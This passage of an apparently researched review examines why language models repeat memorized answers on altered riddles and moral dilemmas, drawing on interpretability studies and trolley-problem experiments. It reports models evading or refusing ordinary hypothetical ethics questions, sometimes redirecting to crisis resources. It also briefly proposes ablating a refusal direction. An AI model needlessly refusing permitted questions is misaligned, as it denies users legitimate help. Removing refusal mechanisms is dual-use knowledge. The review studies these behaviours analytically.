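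Switching off the heads that had appeared with the reasoning training lowered the smaller model's score on that AIME from 30% to 26.6% but raised the larger model's from 40% to 53.3%. The competition has only 30 problems a year, so these changes amount to one problem for the smaller model and four for the larger. Park and colleagues suggest that the added heads help with hard problems but can also cause overthinking on simple ones. That would fit the lower scores some models get on altered puzzles when thinking is turned on, though the study included no such puzzles.

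### Memorized wrong answers in small models

Memorization is easier to study when researchers decide what the model memorizes. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on tasks where most of the answers were right and a small share were deliberately wrong (5% in the main experiments). One task was adding two four-digit numbers. A model that learned to add would get the right answers, but it could reproduce a wrong one, such as 3536 + 4028 = 6108, only by memorizing it.

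The models learned to add before they memorized the false answers in their training data. At one stage, they correctly answered nearly all of the sums that had false answers there, although they had never seen the right ones. By the end, they reproduced the false answers almost perfectly and still added new numbers correctly.

Du and colleagues then used the logit lens to see what a four-layer model was computing for the first digit when it gave a memorized false answer. After the third layer, the right digit ranked first in about half of the cases and the memorized one in about a tenth. After the last layer, the memorized digit ranked first nearly every time, so the model had often worked out the right digit and then replaced it.

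A second task shows that the memorized answers depended on the reasoning. To answer a typical question, "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", a model has to find Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. If the model had memorized a false answer, it could give that answer without identifying Drew, by connecting it with the whole question. Yet when the researchers removed the traces of Drew from the activations, the model became less likely to give the memorized answer. The effect was smaller than on questions the model answered by reasoning, but still substantial.

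One test counts against the idea that a model stores memorized answers in a look-up table, with the question as the key. Researchers disabled important attention heads one or two at a time. If the model used a look-up table, damage to any part of the key should make the entry impossible to find. But disabling the heads usually did only moderate damage to the memorized answers, which suggests that the model spread the information over many words and intermediate results.

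In the addition task, the researchers traced some of the memorization to single neurons. One neuron was strongly active for sums in certain ranges, including the range of the correct answer to 3536 + 4028. After the model memorized a false answer to that problem, the neuron's activity on it fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its activity on other sums changed little. When they restored the feed-forward activity from before memorization, the model lost most of its memorized answers but could still add.

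The result about look-up tables could explain how a memorized answer survives an edit to a riddle. A table that needed an exact match would fail as soon as someone changed a word, and the model would have to work out the answer. If storage is spread over many words, the model could still produce the memorized answer when most of them are present, and an altered riddle keeps most of its words. This is an inference, because Du and colleagues disabled parts of the model rather than changing the question.

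Unlike a model that names the horse, however, these models gave their false answers only to particular sums and not to new ones. One likely reason is that the training data contained thousands of correct sums for comparison, whereas a famous riddle has few variants with different answers. Repeating the experiment with fewer correct sums could show whether the models would then give the memorized answers to new sums too.

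The finding that a model can compute the right answer and then discard it fits what Ran and colleagues saw in models' outputs, a gap between judging a formula and using it. It doesn't show that large models do this with riddles, since the small models had four or eight layers and answered without writing out any reasoning.

### Starting a recitation and continuing it

When the model names the horse, there may also be a moment at which it begins to recite. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for such a moment in GPT-Neo-125m, a very small model from 2021, in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*. They found 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could recite, meaning that when given 50 tokens it reproduced the next 50 exactly. They then shortened the opening of each passage until the model produced a different continuation.

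The token at this point of divergence determines whether the model recites. The researchers found one circuit that produces this token and another that keeps the recitation going once it has started. The first had 141 connections, or 0.43% of those in the model, and the second had as few as 14.

The circuit for starting a recitation also mattered for continuing it. When the researchers replaced its activations with ones from a different continuation, the model's accuracy on the next memorized token fell from 97% to about 13%. The circuits for continuing were much less able to start a recitation. Recitation was also easier to stop than to start across different kinds of text. On ordinary web pages, interfering with the starting circuit cut accuracy on the memorized token from 90.5% to 5.2%, but using the 14-connection circuit to bring recitation back raised accuracy to only 23.8%.

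If something similar happens with riddles, the model may commit to an answer as it starts responding, so an altered detail would have to take effect before then. But there are good reasons not to rely on these circuits. They worked poorly when the researchers disabled connections in other standard ways, such as setting them to zero. Several of the published examples are also formulaic sentences about athletes, which a model could partly guess without having memorized the page.

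### When the prompt contradicts memory

The closest analogue to an altered riddle is a prompt that contradicts a memorized fact. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for Poland's capital. A model could answer "London", following the prompt, or "Warsaw", from memory.

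The main model studied, Pythia-1.4b, was trained on the Pile, so the researchers could count how often each name appeared in its pretraining text. The more often the text mentioned a country, the more often the model gave the memorized capital. Larger models in the same family gave memorized capitals more often, starting with the most frequently mentioned countries. This is fairly direct support for the frequency prior when the question contradicts what the model learned.

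The researchers then measured how much each attention head raised the score of the memorized capital relative to the city in the prompt. Some heads consistently favored the memorized capital, and others favored the city in the prompt. The researchers picked one head that favored the memorized capital, a "memory head", and multiplied its output by −0.7. Before the change, the model answered with the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the memorized capital 43% of the time. Afterward, it answered with the city in the prompt 86% of the time and the memorized capital 4% of the time.

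Reversing this head could change many answers even if it was only one of several contributors to the memorized answers. Multiplying by a negative number does more than switch a head off, because it makes the head suppress the answer it used to support. Intervening in the opposite direction had a much smaller effect, raising memorized answers from 43% to about 50%.

The change also flattened the relation between frequency and the model's answers. Frequency may therefore act partly through this head, although memorized answers had fallen to 4%, which left little for frequency to influence. The same change failed on a broader set of facts about companies, people and dates. Yu and colleagues found that the head mostly promoted geographical words, so it apparently dealt with places rather than memory in general.

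*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model continued with the false answer, "Google", 96% of the time. Two of its attention heads favored the memorized answer, "Apple", mainly by lowering the score of "Google". They did little to raise the score of "Apple".

The researchers increased these two GPT-2 heads' attention to the word "Google" fivefold, which raised the share of memorized answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, a similar change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. Switching off the two GPT-2 heads reduced memorized answers from about 4% to less than 1%.

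Models also gave the memorized answer more often when the two candidate answers were similar in meaning, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. A similar tendency may help explain why models easily override a small edit to a riddle, although replacing one company's name with another is a much simpler change than most changes in altered riddles.

### Heads that change roles

Later studies suggest that the picture of memory heads competing with prompt heads is too simple. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the work of Ortu and colleagues. Only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small met the original condition that the model should know the true answer. After filtering the prompts by this condition, they still reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia.

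In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the heads were much less specialized. The result also depended on the prompt's form. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated half-sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", the score of the false answer fell markedly. Part of the original effect therefore came from the model's tendency to finish a repeated sentence in the same way. More than half of the original set concerned vehicles, computers and electronics, and changing the heads worked poorly on topics that were rare in it.

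*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) compared prompts that merely substitute a false answer with prompts in which coherent text supports the false answer. Half of the attention heads that most strongly pushed the model toward the prompt's answer in the first case pushed it toward the memorized answer in the second. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) takes this as a sign that the 2023 finding doesn't generalize well and that changing a single head may not steer a model reliably.

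Attention heads are also only part of the mechanism. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes earlier work that traced errors either to attention heads failing to retain information from the prompt or to feed-forward networks overwriting it with memorized knowledge. Either could cause a model to get an altered riddle wrong. If the cause is overwriting, the model might take in the altered detail correctly and lose it in a later layer.

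These experiments are limited as an explanation for errors on altered riddles because their prompts contain the competing answer. A model can follow the prompt by copying "London" or "Google", but the right answer to an altered riddle is often missing from the text. For example, "What lives if you feed it and thrives if you give it water?" doesn't contain the word "plant", so a head that copies from the prompt can't produce it, and the model has to infer it. This may be why models often follow a plainly stated false fact but give the stock answer to so many altered riddles.

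### Attention weights as explanations

The work on conflicting facts also shows why a large attention weight doesn't explain an answer. In GPT-2, the heads that promoted "Google" and the heads that suppressed it all attended mainly to the same word, so a map of the attention weights would look much the same for both groups.

The reason is that a weight determines only how much information a head takes from a token. Other parts of the head determine what it does with that information:

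head output = sum of (attention weight × information the head extracts from the token)

An attention head can respond to a word by making it more likely, making it less likely or promoting something else. Raising the head's attention weight on the word strengthens whichever effect the head already has. In GPT-2, increasing two particular heads' attention to the false answer made the model repeat it less. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports the opposite result for other heads. Increasing their attention to a passage in the prompt made the model answer from the passage instead of from memory.

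For the car-wash question, researchers would therefore need to measure how much each attention head adds to the scores of "walk" and "drive", then alter the head and see whether the answer changes.

### Moral concepts before and after tuning

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared the internals of seven base models with those of their chat versions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

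The study uses a theory from psychology that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, the researchers wrote or collected about 200 short scenarios and calculated a direction as Hong and colleagues did, by subtracting one average from another. Their comparison set included breaches of ordinary social norms, such as bad manners, to separate moral wrongs from behavior that is merely odd or rude. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern.

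All five directions picked out the relevant posts in all seven base models, though the separation was sometimes slight. The researchers required only that a direction score a relevant post higher than a comparison post more than 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and they reported each direction at the layer where it worked best. The results are good evidence that base models represent moral distinctions to some degree, but not that they represent all of them clearly.

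Later training changed these distinctions differently across models. The study's measure of separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 in the base models. After chat training, it rose by 0.35 for care in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but fell by 0.09 to 0.34 for all five concerns in Qwen2.5 7B. It changed little in Llama 3.1 70B. These results are hard to reconcile with chat training having a single effect on moral concepts.

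Steering a model along the direction for one moral concern increased the weight of that concern in its questionnaire answers, and steering it the opposite way reduced that weight. The effect was close to proportional in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. Chat training made the Qwen models harder to steer and the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral models easier to steer.

The researchers also broke the broad directions into narrower features using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the features for care included one group for physical suffering and another for emotional distress. Steering with the ten features closest to a concern usually worked at least as well as steering with the original direction.

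None of this rules out a scripted response. A model could represent care and fairness in much the same way before and after training and still learn to answer every trolley problem with a balanced summary. The questionnaire measured how much weight the models gave each concern, and the main experiments included no dilemmas. Like most comparisons of base and chat models, the study also can't separate the effects of preference training from those of training on demonstrations.

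This evidence makes it less plausible that chat training created the models' moral concepts from nothing. If a chat model's answer doesn't account for the second trolley track being empty, the reason is unlikely to be that its base model lacked moral concepts. It would be more useful to look for a direction that represents the response itself, such as one that separates replies that choose an option from replies that decline to choose. A 2024 paper by Arditi and others, which Hong and colleagues cite, set a precedent by reporting that a single direction mediates refusals in language models.

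Researchers could look for a similar direction in a chat model, remove it and test the model on real and altered dilemmas. If the model then chose to pull the lever in a trolley problem where the side track was empty, the memorized answer would have been masking a correct judgment. If it still discussed sacrificing one person to save five, it probably hadn't registered the change.

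## Moral and non-moral altered problems compared

Most of the evidence so far comes from riddles, puzzles and physics problems. Moral problems may be different, because people who rate replies to moral questions can reward tone as well as conclusions, and many moral questions have no answer that everyone accepts. But if models get altered moral problems wrong for the same reasons they get altered riddles wrong, we don't need a separate explanation.

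### Medical cases with the conflict removed

*ChatGPT-o1 and the Pitfalls of Familiar Reasoning in Medical Ethics* (Soffer, Sorin and colleagues, 2024) tested several models, including OpenAI's o1, on altered moral and non-moral problems. The moral problems were standard medical ethics cases, rewritten so that the conflict was already resolved. In some, the patient had disclosed the critical information, and in others the parents had consented. The models still discussed the usual conflict as if it were unresolved. They made similar errors on altered puzzles, and o1 recognized the changes in only a few instances.

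The preprint gives examples but no error rates, so it can't show whether the ethics cases were harder than the puzzles. Mount Sinai, the New York institution where two of the researchers work, announced a journal version in 2025 and said the team planned to test a wider range of clinical examples.

Deciding what counts as an error here also takes judgment. A careful doctor who hears that the parents have consented might still mention what would happen if they changed their minds. But an answer is clearly wrong if it treats the consent as missing.

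All three explanations fit these cases. Teaching materials usually present the disputed version, since a case in which everyone agrees makes a poor exercise, so that version is probably much more common in pretraining text. A phrase such as "parental consent" could cue the model to recall the dispute. Raters may also prefer replies that treat any medical decision as delicate.

Models make a similar error in diagnosis, where moral caution has no obvious role. *MedEinst* (2026) tests medical cases in which a key piece of evidence points away from the usual diagnosis. When DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B failed, they never mentioned the evidence, mentioned it but kept the usual diagnosis, or invented a mechanism to make it fit. GPT-5 sorted the failures, including its own, though human experts checked a subset. A familiar case can therefore mislead a model without any moral content, and familiarity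 alone may explain the errors in the ethics cases too.

### The surgeon riddle

In Soffer and colleagues' version of the surgeon riddle, only the boy is in the accident, his father is the surgeon and his mother is a social worker. The models still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. It's hard to see this as sensibly correcting a typo, because nobody would write by accident that the mother is a social worker.

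The surgeon riddle is a popular example of the error, but it can't distinguish between the three explanations because it fits all of them. "The mother" is the usual answer on the web, as the frequency prior requires. The surgeon's line about being unable to operate on "my son" is distinctive enough to be a cue. Developers also train models to avoid gender stereotypes, and raters may have rewarded replies that point out that a surgeon can be a woman. If a model adds a lesson about gender assumptions, that doesn't show that this training caused the error, because explanations of the original riddle often include the same lesson.

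The personal blog post *claudes dirty secrets* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different wrong answer to an altered version, that the boy must have two fathers. A system prompt with advice about classic puzzles didn't fix this. "Two fathers" isn't the stock answer, so the model wasn't simply reciting. It seems to have taken into account that the surgeon was a man, but still treated the question as one that needed a surprising solution. The post also reports that some other models answered "the mother" even when part of the riddle was missing, which suggests that a fragment can be enough to trigger the answer. These are one person's trials, so they show only that such replies occur.

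The comparison of base and chat models proposed earlier would also show whether the model already preferred "mother" to "father" before chat training, and whether that training strengthened the preference.

To test whether a model has learned a script about stereotypes, researchers would also need a question that doesn't resemble the riddle. Suppose Dana's father is a pilot, her mother is a teacher, and the pilot of Dana's flight announces that his daughter is on board. If a chat model answered that the pilot was Dana's mother and its base model didn't, a learned habit of challenging stereotypes would be a likely cause. If both models made the error only on the surgeon riddle, familiarity with the riddle's text would be the better explanation.

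### Reciting a verdict and avoiding one

Altered moral problems allow two kinds of error. A model can recite a stock verdict, the decision that usually accompanies the well-known dilemma, or it can give a stock evasion, such as saying that the question is complex, summarizing both sides evenly or refusing to answer.

Famous dilemmas have stock verdicts. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) tested eight models on several of these dilemmas. In the standard trolley problem, where the side track has one person on it, seven chose to pull the lever and one declined to choose. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a bridge into its path. Six models refused to push, one declined to choose and Gemini endorsed pushing. When pressed, all eight excused Heinz, who steals a drug to save his dying wife. The paper infers that the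 models reproduce the moral weight people attach to personal force and intention. But a model that had only memorized the popular verdict on each dilemma would give the same answers.

A stock verdict is much like the stock answer to a riddle, so the frequency prior or a cue could explain it without anything specific to morality. Evasion fits the scripted-response explanation better, though this depends on its form. Essays about the trolley problem often present both sides without choosing, so a model could learn to do the same in pretraining. An apology followed by a refusal to answer is much less common in ordinary writing about ethics and is more likely to come from later training.

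To detect both errors, researchers need more than one altered dilemma. cpldcpu (2024), in *Misguided Attention*, a public collection of altered puzzles, describes a trolley heading for five dead people and a lever that would send it toward one living person. Pulling the lever would kill someone and save nobody. The version with five living people and an empty side track has the opposite answer:

| Altered trolley problem | Model that always pulls | Model that never acts | Model that declines to choose |
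| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five dead people ahead, one living person on the side track | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Five living people ahead, nobody on the side track | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

A model that always pulls the lever and one that never acts would each get one of the two versions right without detecting the change. Cheung and colleagues found a bias toward inaction in chat models, which would produce the correct answer when the five people are already dead. A correct answer to that version alone is therefore weak evidence that the model detected the change.

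### Moral scenarios changed by a word

The best evidence on stock verdicts comes from short descriptions of behavior. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies and changed the meaning of each by altering a few words, or in one case a single letter. Four models and a final sample of 374 people in the United States rated how ethical each action was, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Each person saw either the original scenarios or the altered ones.

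| Change to the scenario | People, original → altered | GPT-4o mini, original → altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbor → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → +1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
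| Shaking a crying baby → a baby doll, and damaging it | −3.49 → −1.62 | −4.00 → −3.46 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

On average, people's ratings changed by 2.20 points between the two versions, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur. GPT-4o mini rated shaving an elder about as harshly as humiliating him, though its ratings changed somewhat when rats replaced cats.

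The instructions told both people and models that some items might contain surprising words and that these were not errors. If the models had been correcting supposed typos, this note should have discouraged them. Jang and colleagues added a similar note to altered mathematics problems, and that note also left many of the models' wrong answers in place.

Schröder and colleagues attribute the result to models generalizing by similar wording rather than similar meaning. This is compatible with both the frequency prior and the cue explanation. The scenarios are less famous than the surgeon riddle, so a model may never have memorized a verdict on the elder's beard, and the phrase about cutting it off may have been enough to suggest an assault. The ratings can be explained without assuming that models have a script for moral questions. The models had to give a number, so this test was not designed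 to measure evasion.

The Llama result may also indicate when in training the insensitivity to changed meaning arises. Schröder and colleagues describe this model as the foundation model behind Centaur, which suggests the base version, though they don't say so explicitly. If it was the base version, some of the insensitivity existed before chat training. The two OpenAI chat models' responses changed even less, but these models differ from Llama in so many ways that chat training is only one possible reason.

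People's ratings are also an imperfect standard. The altered scenarios often divided people, and disagreement pulls an average toward the middle of the scale, so part of the 2.20-point shift may reflect confusion rather than a new judgment. People also rated helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection" at +1.76. Some of them probably read "into" as "across", which is much the same error that the models made.

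### How GPT-4o avoided the trolley problem

Evidence on evasion comes from an argument about whether better reasoning makes models more utilitarian, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put the trolley problem to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 41.5% of its replies, and o1-mini, which reasons before answering, did so in 99.2%. On the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o never endorsed pushing, and o1-mini endorsed it in 40.1% of its replies.

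Their prompt didn't describe either dilemma. It said that the model knew the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and requested a yes or no with the number of people who would die. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, and then varied the wording. For the trolley problem, GPT-4o's replies changed dramatically (100 replies for each version):

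| Version of the question | Pull | Don't pull | Evasion | Refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dilemma named, "Should I pull the lever?" | 14% | 17% | 48% | 21% |
| The same, with "No or Yes" in place of "Yes or No" | 14% | 14% | 47% | 25% |
| Dilemma named, "Should you pull the lever?" | 38% | 59% | 3% | 0% |
| Dilemma named, "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
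| Dilemma described, "Should I pull the lever?" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

"Evasion" here means a reply that discusses the dilemma without choosing, and "refusal" means a short statement that the model can't help. Together they made up 69% of GPT-4o's replies to the original wording.

The evasions became common only when the prompt both named the dilemma and asked what the user should do. Himmelreich attributes the evasions and refusals to the advice wording, "Should I", but the prompts in the supplement show that the described version also asked "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o never evaded that one. When the prompt named the dilemma but asked whether pulling the lever is permissible, GPT-4o answered almost every time.

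Missing details in the short prompt probably don't explain most of the evasive replies. Of the 344 that Himmelreich reviewed from a larger run, 53 mostly asked for more information about the scenario, and the other 291 were long refusals that discussed the complexity of the choice. GPT-4o also answered the permissibility question, which left out the same details.

This is good evidence of a stock evasion that depends on wording. It's plausible that later training produced the evasion, though Himmelreich tested only finished chat models. It isn't evidence of template-matching errors, because only the wording changed. Every version had five people in danger and one person on the side track, so neither "pull" nor "don't pull" was a mistake.

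The percentages in the "pull" column also don't all measure the same view. Someone can consistently think that pulling the lever is permissible without thinking that you ought to do it, so GPT-4o's 99% for the permissibility question and 38% for "Should you" aren't necessarily contradictory.

Another of Himmelreich's versions asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?" and explained what each answer would mean. GPT-4o answered "no", meaning that the user should pull, in 55% of its replies. It had also answered "no" to "Should you pull the lever?" in 59% of its replies, which is the opposite advice. This pattern resembles the preference for "no" that Cheung and colleagues reported. GPT-4o mini answered "yes" to the original question every time and to the negated one 91% of the time, so its apparent utilitarianism on the original question may have been little more than a preference for "yes".

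### The footbridge dilemma

On the trolley problem, GPT-4o mini and both reasoning models usually endorsed pulling the lever however Himmelreich phrased the question, apart from GPT-4o mini's reversal on the negated version. On the footbridge dilemma, wording mattered much more for these models than for GPT-4o. Each cell gives the percentages for push, don't push and refuse, in that order:

| Model | Named, "Should I" | Described, "Should I" | Named, "permissible" |
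| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 97 / 2 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 / 12 / 86 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 |
| o3 | 5 / 40 / 55 | 43 / 27 / 30 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

These results count against a general script of avoiding moral dilemmas. In the original wording, GPT-4o avoided most of the trolley questions but firmly rejected pushing someone off the footbridge. o3-mini always endorsed pulling the lever but refused most of the footbridge questions. Any scripts must cover a narrower category than moral dilemmas, and they differ between models from the same developer.

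GPT-4o's firm "no" is hard to interpret because the popular verdict on the footbridge dilemma is also the cautious advice. The model would give the same answer if it were reciting that verdict, favoring inaction by habit, or following a rule against helping with violence.

The refusals look more like scripted responses set off by a cue. Pfeffer and colleagues thought that content restrictions on violence probably caused them. The most conspicuous part of the short prompt is its question about pushing a person off a bridge. The described version includes the same act but also mentions the trolley and the five people, and o3-mini never refused it. In the earlier study's data, Himmelreich found that o1-mini had treated the footbridge question as a real crisis 28 times and directed the user to mental health resources, but had never done this for the trolley problem.

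Himmelreich concludes that reasoning made the models' trolley answers more stable rather than more utilitarian, and that the footbridge results partly support the original claim. The tests cover only OpenAI models that are now old, and Himmelreich didn't register the analysis in advance. But the effects of wording on GPT-4o and o3-mini are far too large to be due to chance.

### The same prompt nine days later

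GPT-4o's replies to the original trolley prompt also changed over time, even though the prompt stayed the same. Himmelreich ran the prompt 1,000 times on March 5, 2026 and 100 times on March 14, using the same version of the model that Pfeffer and colleagues had tested. The share of replies that endorsed pulling the lever fell from 30% to 14%, a drop that chance would rarely produce.

| Data | Pull | Don't pull | Evasion or refusal | "Pull" as a share of clear answers |
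| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pfeffer and colleagues, 2024 | 41.5% | 30.7% | 27.8% | 57% |
| Himmelreich, March 5, 2026 | 30.3% | 20.7% | 49.0% | 59% |
| Himmelreich, March 14, 2026 | 14% | 17% | 69% | 45% |

The last column, calculated from the others, suggests that the model's verdict changed much less than how often it gave one. The 45% comes from only 31 clear answers, so it could easily differ from 59% by chance. The rise in evasions and refusals is much clearer.

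Himmelreich suspects a change in the systems that run the model, perhaps in OpenAI's safety filters. If so, some of the stock evasion didn't come from the model's training. Researchers who want to attribute evasions to preference training would do better to use open-weight models on their own machines, where nobody can change the surrounding system during the experiment.

### Edits that leave the conflict alone

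In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used everyday conflicts to test more broadly what changes a model's verdict. They collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each post without changing the underlying conflict, then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B who was at fault.

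Small surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Repetition alone would produce about as many changes, since the models' verdicts varied between runs on 4–13% of the unedited posts. Point-of-view edits, in which Gemini retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's special vocabulary, changed 24.3% of verdicts. Removing the vocabulary may have mattered as much as changing the narrator, because those terms are a strong cue for the verdicts that forum users usually give.

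Adding remarks about blame also changed the models' verdicts. Models put more blame on narrators who admitted to a pattern of similar behavior or mentioned that other people disapproved, and often on narrators who insisted they had done nothing wrong.

The format of the question had the largest effect. When the researchers changed whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, or moved the instructions to the system prompt, verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that very subtle changes to option labels could also change conclusions about models' moral preferences.

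These experiments show that moral verdicts depend on presentation, but they can't reveal template-matching errors. All of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edits were meant to preserve the conflict, so a model that weighs the details carefully should keep its verdict, but so will a model that ignores them and recites a stock verdict. The low rate of change after surface edits is therefore consistent with either. Telling them apart requires edits that should change the verdict, like those in Schröder and colleagues' study.

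Wording also affects scores on non-moral problems, but a mathematics problem has a right answer, so researchers can count some of the changed answers as errors. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that correctness is undefined for these moral judgments. Verdicts changed most often when the models had originally blamed nobody.

Thinking before answering seems to change moral verdicts only a little. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five model families with thinking on and off. The verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. In every family, the ethical framework given as the reason changed more often than the verdict. Thinking had a larger effect on altered puzzles in tests by Jang and colleagues, where it changed some models' scores by 20 points or more. But the 2026 study didn't test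 altered dilemmas, where longer thinking might help a model detect that the conflict is gone.

### Testing both kinds on the same models

*Misguided Attention* includes an altered moral dilemma and dozens of altered puzzles, so it can be used to compare the two. In a version from November 2024, cpldcpu informally noted which models had solved some of the items. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo solved a trolley problem in which the five people are already dead. GPT-4o also solved a simplified version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing among three doors, but GPT-4 Turbo failed it. No model consistently solved a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat is dead before it goes into the box.

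The moral problem was evidently not much harder than the others, and it may have been easier than the dead cat problem. But it's the only moral dilemma in the collection, the models are old, and the results are notes rather than scores. GPT-4o could also have declined to pull the lever because of a general bias toward inaction.

Comparing average scores on moral and non-moral problems wouldn't settle the question, even with many more items. The moral problems might be more famous, or their alterations less noticeable, and either difference could produce a gap in scores without any special moral response. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking a factual and a moral question about the same altered text. For the trolley heading toward five dead people, they could ask, in separate conversations, how many living people would die if the lever were pulled and whether to pull it.

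The agreed answer to the factual question is one, so a model that describes five lives at stake has missed the change. If a model correctly answers that pulling the lever would kill one person and leaving it alone would kill nobody, but still advises pulling it, it has recited a stock verdict. If it answers correctly but then says the choice is difficult and philosophers disagree about it, it has given a stock evasion. Running the same questions on base models would show which of these responses existed before chat training.
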